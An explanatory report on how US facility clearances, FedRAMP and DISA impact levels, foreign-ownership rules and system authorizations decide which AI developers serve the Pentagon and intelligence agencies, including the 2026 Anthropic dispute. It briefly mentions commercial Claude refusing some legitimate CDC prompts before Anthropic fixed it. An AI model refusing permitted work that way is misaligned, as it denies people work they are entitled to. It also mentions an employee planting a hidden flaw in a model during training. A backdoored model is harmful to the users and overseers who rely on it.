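# How Security Clearances and Cloud Authorizations Decide Which AI Developers Serve the Military and Intelligence Agencies

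## Classified work and the approvals an AI developer needs

A company that wants to sell an artificial intelligence (AI) system to the US military or an intelligence agency for secret work needs several security approvals. The government must clear the company itself, authorize the cloud service that will run the system, and approve both the network and the particular installation. The company must also accept the government's contract terms, and the government can still exclude a supplier. Most of these requirements predate large language models, the kind of AI behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, but they now strongly influence which AI developers work for the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025).

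### Secrets and the networks that carry them

US officials classify information at one of three levels, according to the harm they expect a leak to cause. Executive Order 13526 reserves Top Secret for information whose disclosure could cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, Secret for "serious damage", and Confidential for "damage". The classifying official must be able to identify or describe the damage. To access classified information, the Code of Federal Regulations requires a person to have a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the information.

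Secret and Top Secret information travels on networks that the government keeps apart from the internet, and AI developers want to reach these networks. SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, serves the Defense and State Departments and carries material up to Secret. The Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, or JWICS, carries Top Secret material, mainly for intelligence work.

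Both also belong to a wider legal category, the national security system, which includes government information systems used for intelligence, for commanding military forces, or inside weapons. Some of these systems hold no classified information. The Pentagon also runs commercial AI models on unclassified systems, chiefly GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's classified and unclassified AI work differ in suppliers, deployment methods and security levels.

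### How a developer delivers a model

A large language model is a file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. Anyone with the file and enough specialized chips can run the model. An organization that runs another company's model is called the host, and in government work it is usually a cloud provider or a defense contractor. If the developer has a live connection to the host's computers, it can inspect requests, block some of them and install a newer version at any time. An air-gapped system has no connection to the internet or to the developer's own systems, so the developer's control largely ends once the host loads the weights.

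The fullest public account of this arrangement comes from a lawsuit that Anthropic brought in 2026, after the Pentagon excluded it as a supplier. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once Anthropic has provided the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot see what users type, alter the model or shut it down. The model is static, so updating it means training a complete replacement, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon test before the Pentagon uses it operationally. The judge took these facts largely from declarations filed by Anthropic, which has a stake in the case. But the government offered nothing to rebut them, and it backed away from its earlier claim that the company had a back door into deployed models. The order covers only Anthropic, and other developers may have different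 arrangements.

On a classified network, an AI model tends to run inside other software. One expert told Scientific American that Claude ran on top of existing programs in tightly controlled parts of the classified environment, with no link to anything that could fire a weapon. Replacing a supplier therefore means undoing each integration.

Delivery of this kind also changes what a developer can do about misuse. The commercial version of Claude has three safeguards against harmful use: training that makes the model follow human intentions more reliably, automatic filters that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes interrupt it, and a usage policy that customers accept. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security users, keeps only part of this. Its monitor gives prompts a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The usage policy applies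 to Pentagon work only as a contract, since Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it. That leaves the developer with the influence it has before delivery, through training and negotiation.

Commercial safeguards can interfere with legitimate official work, which is one reason to build a separate government model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem.

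### The approvals and who decides them

Accreditation is the whole process of assessing and approving a facility, cloud service or network for sensitive data. A developer faces the decisions roughly in this order, though it can skip some if its host already holds the approvals.

1. Clearance of the company. A facility clearance (FCL) is the government's finding that a company, as distinct from a person, may have access to classified information. The responsible security agency decides, which for Anthropic was the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency.

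2. Authorization of the cloud service. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) assesses the service and grants it a provisional authorization at a particular impact level (IL), the Pentagon's scale for how sensitive the data may be. DISA builds on FedRAMP, the government-wide program that authorizes cloud services for unclassified federal data.

3. Approval of the network and the system. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, sets binding security rules for classified networks. A named official in the military service or agency that will use the particular system then signs an authorization to operate (ATO), which accepts the risk of running it.

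4. Contract terms. The buying agency settles these with the developer or the host, within limits that its leaders set. Since January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has required an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the Pentagon use a model for every lawful purpose, in all its contracts for AI services.

5. Exclusion of a supplier. The defense secretary can designate a company a supply-chain risk and keep it out of the Pentagon's national security systems. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress.

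Under the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company may not apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, requesting the clearance because the company needs to see classified information to do a job. Foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) can bar the company from clearance if the security agency judges the influence too great. Anthropic's vetting took 18 months and ended in a Top Secret clearance.

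DISA authorizes individual cloud services, not the companies that sell them, according to its slides on the *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*. *DoD Cloud Assessment Process* (Bass, 2015) describes a procedure in which the user's own organization relies on that authorization but decides separately whether to grant an ATO to the system it has built on the service. Two military programs on the same cloud can therefore reach different decisions.

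DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines four impact levels. IL2 covers unclassified information that needs no special control, IL4 covers controlled unclassified information, IL5 adds unclassified national security systems, and IL6 covers information up to Secret. The guide leaves missions above Secret to other policies. When the War Department announced agreements with eight companies in May 2026, it also mentioned putting their AI on "Impact Level 7" networks. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* describes IL7 as the level for highly restricted data. Outsiders can therefore read DISA's requirements for IL6 in some detail, but the guide has no equivalent for IL7.

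In June 2026, President Trump reestablished the Committee on National Security Systems, which oversees the security of classified networks, and gave it power to issue binding directives to every owner and operator of these systems, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He also reinforced the existing role of the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, as "National Manager" for these systems, so that the agency's technical resources can go into defending them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued the same month, requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system in the field without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against that policy, subject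 to waivers of up to a year.

A developer can hold these approvals and still be designated a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance, and Claude had FedRAMP and Pentagon authorization for the most sensitive unclassified work, when Hegseth gave the company that designation in early 2026. A federal judge ruled it unlawful in August, but a separate designation under another law was still before an appeals court in September.

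### What is in dispute

The approvals affect developers' safety practices, how much the government depends on a few suppliers, and oversight of how agencies use AI. Officials, companies and critics disagree about each.

The dispute over safety practices is about who decides what a model may do. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on Pentagon use but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Hegseth replied that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Restricting the Pentagon to lawful uses may not be enough while the law trails the technology. If it is not, someone has to add the missing limits, and a supplier that can neither see nor stop a use is poorly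 placed to do that. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right* presents separate assessments of the June memorandum by two former national security officials, Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, formerly of the NSA, thinks the memorandum leaves open who may set the limits, and would give the job to Congress.

There is less disagreement about whether dependence is a problem. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September 2026 that relying on a single model had been a mistake. By then, about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved from Anthropic to other developers. Michael wants more suppliers, and the June memorandum also directs agencies to use models from multiple vendors. Nguyen accepts that this stops any one vendor from becoming a choke point, but the government still relies on computing infrastructure and models that it does not own and, in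 his view, could not replicate. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of one of its leading AI companies. Excluding one of the strongest developers is hard to reconcile with a policy of using many suppliers.

People disagree about how far the government can check itself. Under the June memorandum, commanders and agency heads are responsible for lawful use, and the national security agencies develop their own testing methods. The Biden administration had sent the most advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary tests. Horowitz sees more continuity than change in the policy. He thinks responsibility belongs with a human chain of command, provided the people in it respect outside checks, but he doubts that this White House does. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National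 Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) is harsher, describing the memorandum's commitments to constitutional rights as lip service.

### What the public can know

Secrecy limits the public evidence on this subject, and some of that secrecy is probably unnecessary. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported that officials acknowledged high error rates and frequent over-classification in an August 2026 notice to industry. Hundreds of people have the authority to classify information in the first place, and the Pentagon has a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. In October, its deputy secretary ordered a trial of AI tools for managing classification, to begin within six months. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce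 classification mistakes but might also make them happen faster.

Other gaps come from the approval rules. A company may not use its facility clearance for advertising or promotion, so one that doesn't mention a clearance may still hold one. Readers must ask DISA for the letter authorizing Microsoft's Secret-level cloud, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. The June memorandum calls for a classified annex. The War Department published no contract terms when it announced its eight agreements, and Federal News Network could not determine how the department would use the tools or when they would arrive.

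The remaining sources are all incomplete in some way. Published rules set out what must happen, but not whether it does. Audits and official counts check that, though they usually appear years later and often with passages removed. Announcements by agencies and companies give the date of a deployment, but both have reasons to exaggerate its size. Only parts of contracts and usage policies become public, test results on models in classified use are seldom released, and foreign governments' rules are useful mainly for comparison. Court records have been unusually informative because Anthropic's suit put on file the e-mails between Amodei and Michael and the four-page memorandum behind the company's exclusion, but they cover only one company during a dispute. The best available figure for the scale of use is the Pentagon's report of more than 1.3 million GenAI.mil users after five months, but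 that is a different network, and the Pentagon gave no count for classified systems.

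## What the rules require of a company

US companies obtain facility clearances through the National Industrial Security Program. Its rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), and an AI developer follows the same procedure as a shipbuilder or an engineering firm. The Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence each oversee their own contractors under the program. If one of them has already cleared a company, the others should accept that finding instead of making their own. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees contractors for the Pentagon and, by agreement, for 35 other agencies, so a developer will usually deal with DCSA.

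### From sponsor to clearance

A sponsor can request a clearance for a company as early as the bidding stage if bidders need access to classified information to compete, but a company cannot get one just in case it proves useful later. Similarly, a contractor may request only as many employee clearances as its contracts require, and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees".

Whether an AI developer needs a clearance depends on its role in the contract and its access to classified information. The rulebook defines access as the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of that information. A developer that hands over the model's weights and never sees what users type does not have access. If a cleared cloud provider holds the government contract and licenses the model, the developer can probably stay uncleared, unless its engineers help to install or repair the model on the classified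 network. But if the developer holds the main contract, it needs a clearance at least as high as those of its subcontractors, even when they do all the classified work.

Once it has a sponsor, the company sends DCSA its corporate records, a list of its key managers and a certificate of its foreign connections, Standard Form 328 (SF-328). The company must be organized under US law, operate in the United States or its territories, and have a record of honest dealing. DCSA can grant an interim clearance at its discretion while its investigations continue. The full process typically takes several months and often much longer, according to *Scaling Defense Tech in 2026 and Beyond* (2026), a guide for startups by the law firm Goodwin.

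Much of the investigation is about the managers. Every cleared company needs people in three posts:

- a senior management official, who answers for the company's operations and cannot delegate that accountability;
- a facility security officer, who supervises the protection of classified information;
- an insider threat official, who runs a program to spot employees who might misuse their access.

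One person may hold more than one post. The managers who hold these posts must be US citizens, barring exceptional circumstances, and must qualify for a personal clearance at the same level as the company's.

DCSA also looks at anyone else who holds a majority interest or can influence the company's management. It may require these people to qualify for clearances too, or let the board exclude them from classified information by formal resolution. The resolution must state that the person does not need access and holds no position from which they could adversely affect the classified work. These rules could be awkward for some AI startups, because a founder without US citizenship cannot ordinarily be the senior management official, and a board may struggle to make that statement about someone who directs the company's research.

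Other employees who are not US citizens have very limited options. DCSA can give a foreign national a limited access authorization if the person has rare skills that a contract urgently needs and no suitable American is readily available. That authorization never covers Top Secret, intelligence or communications security information. A foreign researcher can work on the company's commercial models but cannot join the team that supports a Top Secret network.

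### Where classified work can happen

A facility clearance does not by itself let a company store classified material on its own premises. DCSA decides separately whether the company can do so safely. Without that approval, the company has a non-possessing clearance, which *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors* (Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from permission to hold material on site. Its cleared employees can work with classified material at a government site or in another contractor's cleared building, but they cannot take it back to their own office.

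Whether an AI developer is approved to hold classified data determines where its engineers can work on a government model. With a non-possessing clearance, they could install the model on the host's classified system and fix problems there, but they could not train it on classified data in the company's own data center. For that, the company would need approval to hold the data, and a government official would have to authorize the computers that process it.

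Companies doing intelligence work may also need access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which is intelligence that reveals sources and methods. The Director of National Intelligence controls that access, so a Top Secret facility clearance does not automatically grant it. People handle SCI in accredited secure rooms called SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities). Burkhart and colleagues explain that the time and money needed to build one have kept many smaller and newer suppliers out of classified work. On September 3, 2026, the War Department announced about 50 mobile SCIFs for suppliers to use around the country. These could spare a company with a non-possessing clearance the cost of building its own, but they would not help a company with no clearance. The department has not made clear who will pay for their use.

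### Staying cleared

A clearance has no fixed expiry date, but DCSA inspects each company repeatedly, sometimes without notice, and may examine every area the company controls. The rules set no interval between inspections and leave DCSA to decide how often to inspect based on the risk.

Between visits, the company must inspect itself at least once a year, and its senior management official must certify in writing that it did so and corrected any faults. The company must report suspicious approaches to cleared staff, adverse information about them, any loss of classified material, and changes in its managers or ownership. It must tell DCSA immediately about a cyber incident on a system approved for classified work.

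If a company stops meeting the requirements, DCSA can invalidate its clearance, which bars it from new classified contracts but lets it finish existing ones if the customer agrees. If the company can't or won't protect classified information, DCSA can revoke the clearance. The agency may also end a clearance that the company no longer needs. A developer that loses its only classified contract may therefore eventually lose its clearance too, and have to find another sponsor.

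### Foreign ownership, control or influence

A company is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm its work on a classified contract. A foreign government's power counts even if the government has never used it. The company discloses such connections on the SF-328. If it answers yes to any question, DCSA judges whether the company is under FOCI, how serious the risk is and what would reduce it. A yes answer does not disqualify the company, and the company can appeal DCSA's judgment.

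The rules set no ownership percentage at which foreign influence begins. DCSA weighs several factors together, including the size of the stake at each level of ownership, any espionage against US targets, the sensitivity of the information and whether a foreign government is behind the investor. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, reports that a minority stake may need a remedy starting at 5%. An investor can also have influence without holding many shares. Goodwin warns startups that DCSA may object to an investor's rights to company information, an advisory role or indirect pressure, even if the same investor was acceptable under a federal grant program. DCSA also considers debts to foreign lenders and dependence on foreign customers, which companies usually address by changing the loan, finding other income or separating the classified part of the business.

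DCSA has four main remedies for foreign ownership, and the choice depends mostly on how much the foreign owner can control the board.

A board resolution is the lightest measure for limiting foreign influence over a company. It is used when a foreign investor has too few votes to elect a director and no right to be represented on the board. In the resolution, the directors identify the foreign shareholder and its shares, accept the company's security obligations and certify that the shareholder will have no access to classified information. They repeat the certification each year.

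A security control agreement applies when Americans control a company but a foreign investor is entitled to a seat on its board. The investor keeps the seat, but at least one cleared US citizen with no previous ties to the company or the investor must join the board as an outside director. The agreement does not limit the classified information the company can use.

A special security agreement may be enough when the foreign owner effectively controls the company. The owner has a direct say in the business through its directors, who cannot be a majority of the board. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* describes a board with three cleared outside directors, one or two cleared American officers, and one or two directors who represent the investor and have no clearance. The main drawback is limited access to "proscribed information", which includes Top Secret material, SCI, special access programs,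 communications security and nuclear weapons data. Before releasing any of this, the government may have to make a national interest determination that access is consistent with US security. The Director of National Intelligence must also agree for SCI, the NSA for communications security and the Energy Department for nuclear data.

A proxy agreement goes further and transfers the foreign owner's votes to three cleared US citizens, who sit on the board and run the company independently. The owner keeps the profits and must still consent to a few major decisions: selling the company's main assets, pledging its stock or assets, merging, dissolving and filing for bankruptcy. In return, the company can work with any category of classified information on the same terms as an American-owned one. A voting trust is nearly identical, except that the owner also transfers legal title to its shares.

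Every arrangement except the board resolution requires a permanent security committee of cleared directors to supervise the classified work and a plan to control which technology foreigners can access. DCSA may also require a plan for keeping the company's e-mail and networks separate from the owner's. DCSA meets with the committee at least once a year. Special security and proxy agreements last five years.

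### A hypothetical startup with a sovereign fund

Suppose an AI startup incorporated in Delaware, with American managers, wants to put its model on a Secret network and later on a Top Secret one. One of its investors is a friendly country's sovereign wealth fund. The percentages below follow DCSA's examples, except for the smallest and largest holdings.

| The fund's position | Likely remedy | What the fund keeps | Effect on classified work |
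|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, with no special rights | Perhaps none, though DCSA can ask for one | Ordinary shareholder rights | None |
| 10%, and cannot choose a director | Board resolution | Ordinary shareholder rights | None, once the resolution is in place |
| 25%, with the right to a board seat | Security control agreement | Its seat on the board | None |
| 60%, with effective control | Special security agreement | A minority voice on the board | Top Secret and other proscribed information may need a national interest determination |
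| 60%, with effective control | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Profits and consent to a few major decisions | None |

The fund's rights matter more than the size of its stake. The startup would probably need a security control agreement if the fund held 10% and had negotiated a board seat, but a board resolution might be enough if the fund held 25% and had given up any right to a director. If the fund could veto board decisions, the startup could need something stronger than either. DCSA may also alter its standard agreements for each company, so two startups with the same shareholdings could get different terms, and the difference would not appear in the published rules.

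DCSA is likely to examine the investment more closely because a government owns the fund, and government ownership is itself a factor in its review. Putting an American subsidiary between the fund and the startup would not hide that ownership, since DCSA considers every parent company up to the ultimate one. The Energy Department's procurement *Definitions* similarly treat a domestic company as controlled by a foreign government if that government has the power to influence the choice of directors or officers, even if it doesn't use that power.

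At 60% ownership, the choice between a special security agreement and a proxy agreement depends on which network the startup wants to serve. A special security agreement would be enough for the Secret network and would let the fund keep a say in running the business. For the Top Secret network, a proxy agreement would avoid the need for a national interest determination, but the startup would have to operate as a viable business independent of the fund. That could be difficult for an AI company if the fund also supplied its computing power. Even under a special security agreement, DCSA might want a plan describing the services the fund provides and how the two companies keep their systems separate.

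A startup that is still applying for a clearance is ineligible until its remedy satisfies DCSA, but one that already has a clearance can usually keep it while it negotiates a remedy in good faith, provided classified information is not at risk. If the fund wants to raise its stake from 10% to 25% and gain a board seat, the cleared startup must file an updated SF-328, and it must report any negotiations that could reasonably lead to foreign control. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign acquisitions, may examine a deal in parallel with DCSA. Goodwin advises settling these questions before accepting the money, because an early funding decision can determine which programs a company may join years later.

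### The 2026 proposal for unclassified contracts

So far the government has mainly examined foreign ownership in companies that hold or seek clearances. That leaves out most of the Pentagon's suppliers, including a developer that sells only to an unclassified platform such as GenAI.mil. In 2019 Congress told the Pentagon to close this gap, and on May 7, 2026 the Pentagon proposed a rule to do so (Federal Register, 2026).

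The proposed rule would apply to contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million, whether or not the company has a clearance. A bidder would file an SF-328 and contact details for its beneficial owners (the people or organizations that ultimately own it). The contracting officer could not award the contract, modify it or exercise an option to extend it unless DCSA's online system showed the company as eligible. If DCSA found a risk that the company could reduce, the company would have to agree to a remedy when it won the contract and put it in place within 90 days.

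The law firm Covington reads the proposal alongside a 2024 Pentagon instruction that gives DCSA 25 business days to assess a company and suggest a remedy. After the award, the contractor would have three business days to report a change that might put it or a subcontractor under FOCI, and ten business days to start acting on a warning from DCSA. It would also have to check that each subcontractor above the threshold stayed eligible.

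This would be a large expansion. DCSA has handled roughly 2,000 FOCI cases a year, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), while the Pentagon estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 companies, more than half of them small. The estimate is rough because the Pentagon multiplied the 3,774 companies that win such contracts in an average year by two assumed bidders per award and five assumed subcontractors.

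That count leaves out suppliers of commercial products and services, whose contracts would be exempt unless a senior official decided that a contract posed a potential risk to national security or to "sensitive data, systems, or processes". The Pentagon has not chosen the official or defined the phrase. A developer selling its standard chatbot to the Pentagon might be exempt, unless the official decided that military users' prompts are sensitive data. The case for covering that contract is fairly strong, because the risk comes from who owns the supplier, whether or not the product is commercial. The Pentagon argues that a blanket exemption would exclude the contracts Congress meant to cover.

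Industry wants clearer limits. CODSIA (2026), a council of eight contractors' associations, supports reviewing ownership but fears that officials will treat lawful foreign investment as a reason to exclude a company. It also objects to making eligibility a condition for routine extensions, because a delay at DCSA could interrupt work that is going well. It asks the Pentagon to let such work continue unless DCSA has identified a risk that can't be remedied. CODSIA's members would bear the cost of the rule, so their objections are unsurprising, but Covington raises some of the same problems. The proposal doesn't list the remedies DCSA would use or settle whether DCSA or the customer makes the final decision on risk. A publicly traded company may not even know all its owners, yet it would have to report changes in ownership within three days, however small the stake.

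The Pentagon stopped taking comments on the rule on July 6, 2026. *Analyzing DoD’s Proposal to Require Extensive FOCI Disclosures and Mitigation Measures* (2026), a July 21 note from the law firm Butzel, still described it as a proposal. Covington expected a final version before the end of the year, but none appears to have been published by early December.

### Which developers the rules favor

The clearance rules are easiest to meet for a developer with American managers, mostly American investors and a government customer. A young company without a government customer depends on a cleared contractor to sponsor it. Cleared cloud providers and defense contractors can therefore help decide which developers enter the market. They may also have their own AI products to sell, and the rules do not require them to sponsor competitors.

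A company incorporated abroad cannot hold a US facility clearance, but its American subsidiary can, usually under a special security or proxy agreement. In exceptional cases DCSA may grant a limited clearance for one narrowly defined contract without these safeguards, normally only if the United States has an industrial security agreement with the parent's country. A company that a foreign government owns or controls cannot use this option for Top Secret or other proscribed information. The rules don't list forbidden countries, but nearly all the factors DCSA must weigh would count against, for example, a developer with Chinese state investors.

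These barriers apply to the company seeking access, which need not be the model's developer. If a foreign developer publishes its model's weights, a cleared American host could download them and run the model on a classified network without giving the developer access to classified information. The facility clearance rules would not require DCSA to examine the developer's ownership in that case, though procurement and network security rules might still block the model.

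The rules also don't cover how a model behaves. The eCFR sets nine conditions for holding a clearance, which cover matters such as the company's need for access, legal status, managers and foreign ties. None requires a test of the company's product. An inspector can check who enters a secure room and whether staff have been trained, but the rules don't require the inspector to ask what data the model was trained on or whether it gives reliable answers about a target.

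This also leaves a gap in the scrutiny of people. Researchers who train a commercial model need no clearance if they never see classified information, even if the military later runs the model on a Top Secret network. Every cleared company must run an insider threat program, but the program covers threats to classified information and to the staff who handle it. A company could pass every inspection while an uncleared employee planted a hidden flaw during training. DCSA has a general power to refuse a clearance to a company that poses an unacceptable risk to national security, and it could perhaps use that power against a developer whose models it distrusted, but the rules do not specify when a model's behavior would justify doing so.

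## What the rules require of a cloud service and a network

A facility clearance covers a company, not the computers that run its model. The cloud service and the system built on it need separate approvals, and most of the rules for those approvals treat a model much like any other software.

### FedRAMP's levels and assessors

With FedRAMP, agencies don't each have to assess the same cloud service. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a single standard assessment whose results hundreds of agencies can reuse.

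For years FedRAMP sorted services into Low, Moderate and High, according to how much harm a breach could do. Rules that took effect in July 2026 replace these levels with four classes, A to D, and call the result a certification instead of an authorization. Each agency must still authorize its own use of a service, but according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the word "authorization" had led many people inside and outside government to think that FedRAMP accepted the risk on behalf of every agency.

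The requirements come mostly from a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalog of more than 1,000 security controls, which are individual requirements such as limiting failed login attempts. FedRAMP (2026) lists the minimum controls for each class on the older of its two certification routes. For Class B, they include account management, remote access, insider threat training and event logging. Controls like these govern who can get into a service and what records it keeps, and they apply equally to a payroll program and a chatbot.

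For Classes B to D, an assessment firm that FedRAMP recognizes must have examined the service within the three months before the application. If the assessment is three to nine months old, the firm can update it by reviewing what has changed. The provider must apply in its own name. Assessors used to submit applications for their clients, which confused people about who was responsible for the contents. Providers still choose and pay their assessors, which gives the assessors some reason to please them.

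### The 20x route

The older route, called Rev5 after the fifth revision of the NIST catalog, normally starts with an agency sponsor. Unlike a sponsor that requests a facility clearance, this agency completes its own authorization to operate for the service and sends FedRAMP the signed letter. Finding a sponsor can be hard. Carroll cites the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress and heard from some that wanted new cloud services but would not sponsor them because of the cost, including extra staff or contractors.

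FedRAMP launched a second route, 20x, in 2025. A provider on this route applies to FedRAMP directly and relies on automated checks in place of much of the paperwork. It must meet "key security indicators", for example by logging changes, restricting network traffic and managing user accounts automatically. The higher classes require more checks and a longer record of results.

| Class | Older equivalent | Fresh outside assessment | Automated checks per indicator (20x) | Past results (20x) |
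|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready, a preliminary status | Optional, but needs a recent audit under another recognized scheme | Optional | Optional |
| B | Low | Required | One, recommended | Recommended |
| C | Moderate | Required | At least two | 6 months |
| D | High | Required | At least four | 18 months |

A new service that has not run long enough to have such a record can promise to keep one.

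FedRAMP opened 20x to all providers in June 2026 (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026) and began taking applications for Classes B and C on August 31. As of July, FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot Class D, the highest class, in late 2026 and make it generally available in early 2027. A developer that wants Class D for its own service therefore still depends mainly on Rev5, which closes to new applicants on June 11, 2027. Existing Rev5 certifications stay valid until at least the end of 2028.

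The new rules are stricter in some places and looser in others. A provider that must show six months of automated results has less chance to fix problems just before an inspection. But FedRAMP has removed most of the values it used to set within the controls and now expects providers to set their own. It no longer assumes that all federal data is sensitive enough to need government-validated encryption, so agencies have to check whether a service's encryption suits their data. Meanwhile, FedRAMP (2025) reported that it had cleared its Rev5 backlog and cut final reviews to under 30 days. According to Carroll, FedRAMP also named hiring and keeping enough staff as its greatest risk.

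AI services got special treatment under 20x. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the agency that runs FedRAMP, announced priority for conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely (GSA (2025) described it as a major initiative). To qualify under the criteria of FedRAMP (2025), a service had to:

- offer business features such as single sign-on;
- keep each customer's data separate;
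- show demand from at least five large agencies, or have a recommendation from the federal council of chief information officers;
- be available through the government's main purchasing schedule;
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

The published list had one entry, OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. The company's FedRAMP marketplace entry now shows a Class C certification, and OpenAI (2026) announced the equivalent Moderate authorization in April.

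The criteria favored developers that already had customers in government. Only one criterion dealt with the model itself. It required that anything the model learned by training on a customer's data stay in that customer's environment unless there was permission to move it. No criterion covered accuracy or resistance to misuse. FedRAMP also tied the priority to the 20x pilot, which has ended, so the priority may not help a developer applying now.

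The certified product can differ from the one the public uses. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, government software connects to a separate web address, and the certified version of ChatGPT has only the basic chat mode.

### The Pentagon's impact levels

The Pentagon starts from FedRAMP's results and adds requirements. DISA's *Cloud Computing SRG v1r3* (2018) called the combination FedRAMP+. DISA grants the provisional authorization at all four published levels. The level numbers skip 1 and 3 because DISA merged Level 1 into Level 2 and Level 3 into Level 4 without renumbering the rest, as FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* reported.

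- At IL2, where the data may be material already cleared for the public, the Pentagon accepts a FedRAMP Moderate or High assessment.
- The controlled unclassified information at IL4 includes, for example, personnel records and export-controlled designs.
- IL5 has stricter and more expensive requirements than IL4, because the data sits in a national security system.
- At IL6, the Secret level, a provider whose staff can see the information also needs a facility clearance, and those staff need personal ones.

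The line between IL4 and IL5 depends partly on commanders' judgment. Carroll notes that some guidance lets a commander designate a system as a national security system because of its importance to the mission, and commanders tend to think their own systems are important. Two units with similar data could therefore end up at different levels, and a developer approved only at IL4 could serve one but not the other.

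According to the assessment firm Schellman, DISA's newer guide for providers explains how FedRAMP results also help a service meet the higher levels, IL4, IL5 and IL6. DISA has split its rules between providers and customers, and its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) covers the military organizations that build systems on a commercial cloud.

Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* limits the IL5 approval to specific products and requires customers to use a restricted configuration called Assured Workloads. A cloud provider's authorization for older storage and computing products does not automatically cover a new AI product.

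### What "IL7" means

IL6 was still the highest level in the December 2025 edition of DISA's guide, according to *DoD Cloud Computing SRG*, a summary by the vendor Knox Systems. The Department of War's May 2026 announcement of the eight agreements, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, uses the term IL7 without defining it.

Press accounts conflict on what IL7 means. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) called it "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", which fits the description in Federal News Network. The German broadcaster DW described both IL6 and IL7 as approved for information up to Secret. DW's description is hard to believe, because IL6 already goes up to Secret and a second level would be redundant. IL7 most likely means Top Secret networks. Pentagon officials do treat IL7 as a real level. Andrew Mapes, then the acting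 deputy head of the Pentagon's AI office, told Federal News Network that the department wanted to extend GenAI.mil from IL5 to IL6 and IL7.

The announcement is also weak evidence that anyone had approved the eight companies' products at that level. Breaking Defense described their AI as "now approved" for both kinds of network, but it also quoted a spokesperson saying that some companies were still finalizing contracts. The Department of War wrote only that the companies "will provide resources" for deployment. Such a deal can come well before an official authorizes a working system.

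### How an official authorizes a system

Federal law makes the head of each agency responsible for the security of its information systems. In the Pentagon, the chief information officer (CIO) passes the authority to approve systems to the military services and commands, which assign it to individual authorizing officials. These officials follow NIST's seven-step Risk Management Framework. For example, an Army logistics unit that wants a language model to summarize Secret supply reports would need approval through this process.

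1. Prepare. The unit's program manager finds an authorizing official with power over the system and learns what that official expects.
2. Categorize. The manager decides how sensitive the information is. Secret reports put the system at IL6.
3. Select. The manager chooses controls from the NIST catalog. Most military and intelligence systems need several hundred.
4. Implement. The contractor and the unit put the controls in place and document them.
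5. Assess. Assessors, who may be outside contractors, test whether the controls work.
6. Authorize. The official accepts the remaining risk and signs, or refuses. No contractor can do this.
7. Monitor. The unit keeps checking the system for as long as it runs.

The authorization covers the software and the people and procedures around it, so a second unit that wanted to use the same model to summarize intelligence would normally need its own authorization.

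Carroll's account suggests that officials vary a lot in how strictly they apply the published steps. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, each responsible for a different area. They use different forms, interpret the guidance differently and rarely publish which controls matter most to them. There is no central directory, so programs look for an official through personal contacts. Some programs go "authorizing official shopping" for one who seems to want less documentation. At least one program run by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, faced a backlog of more than a year.

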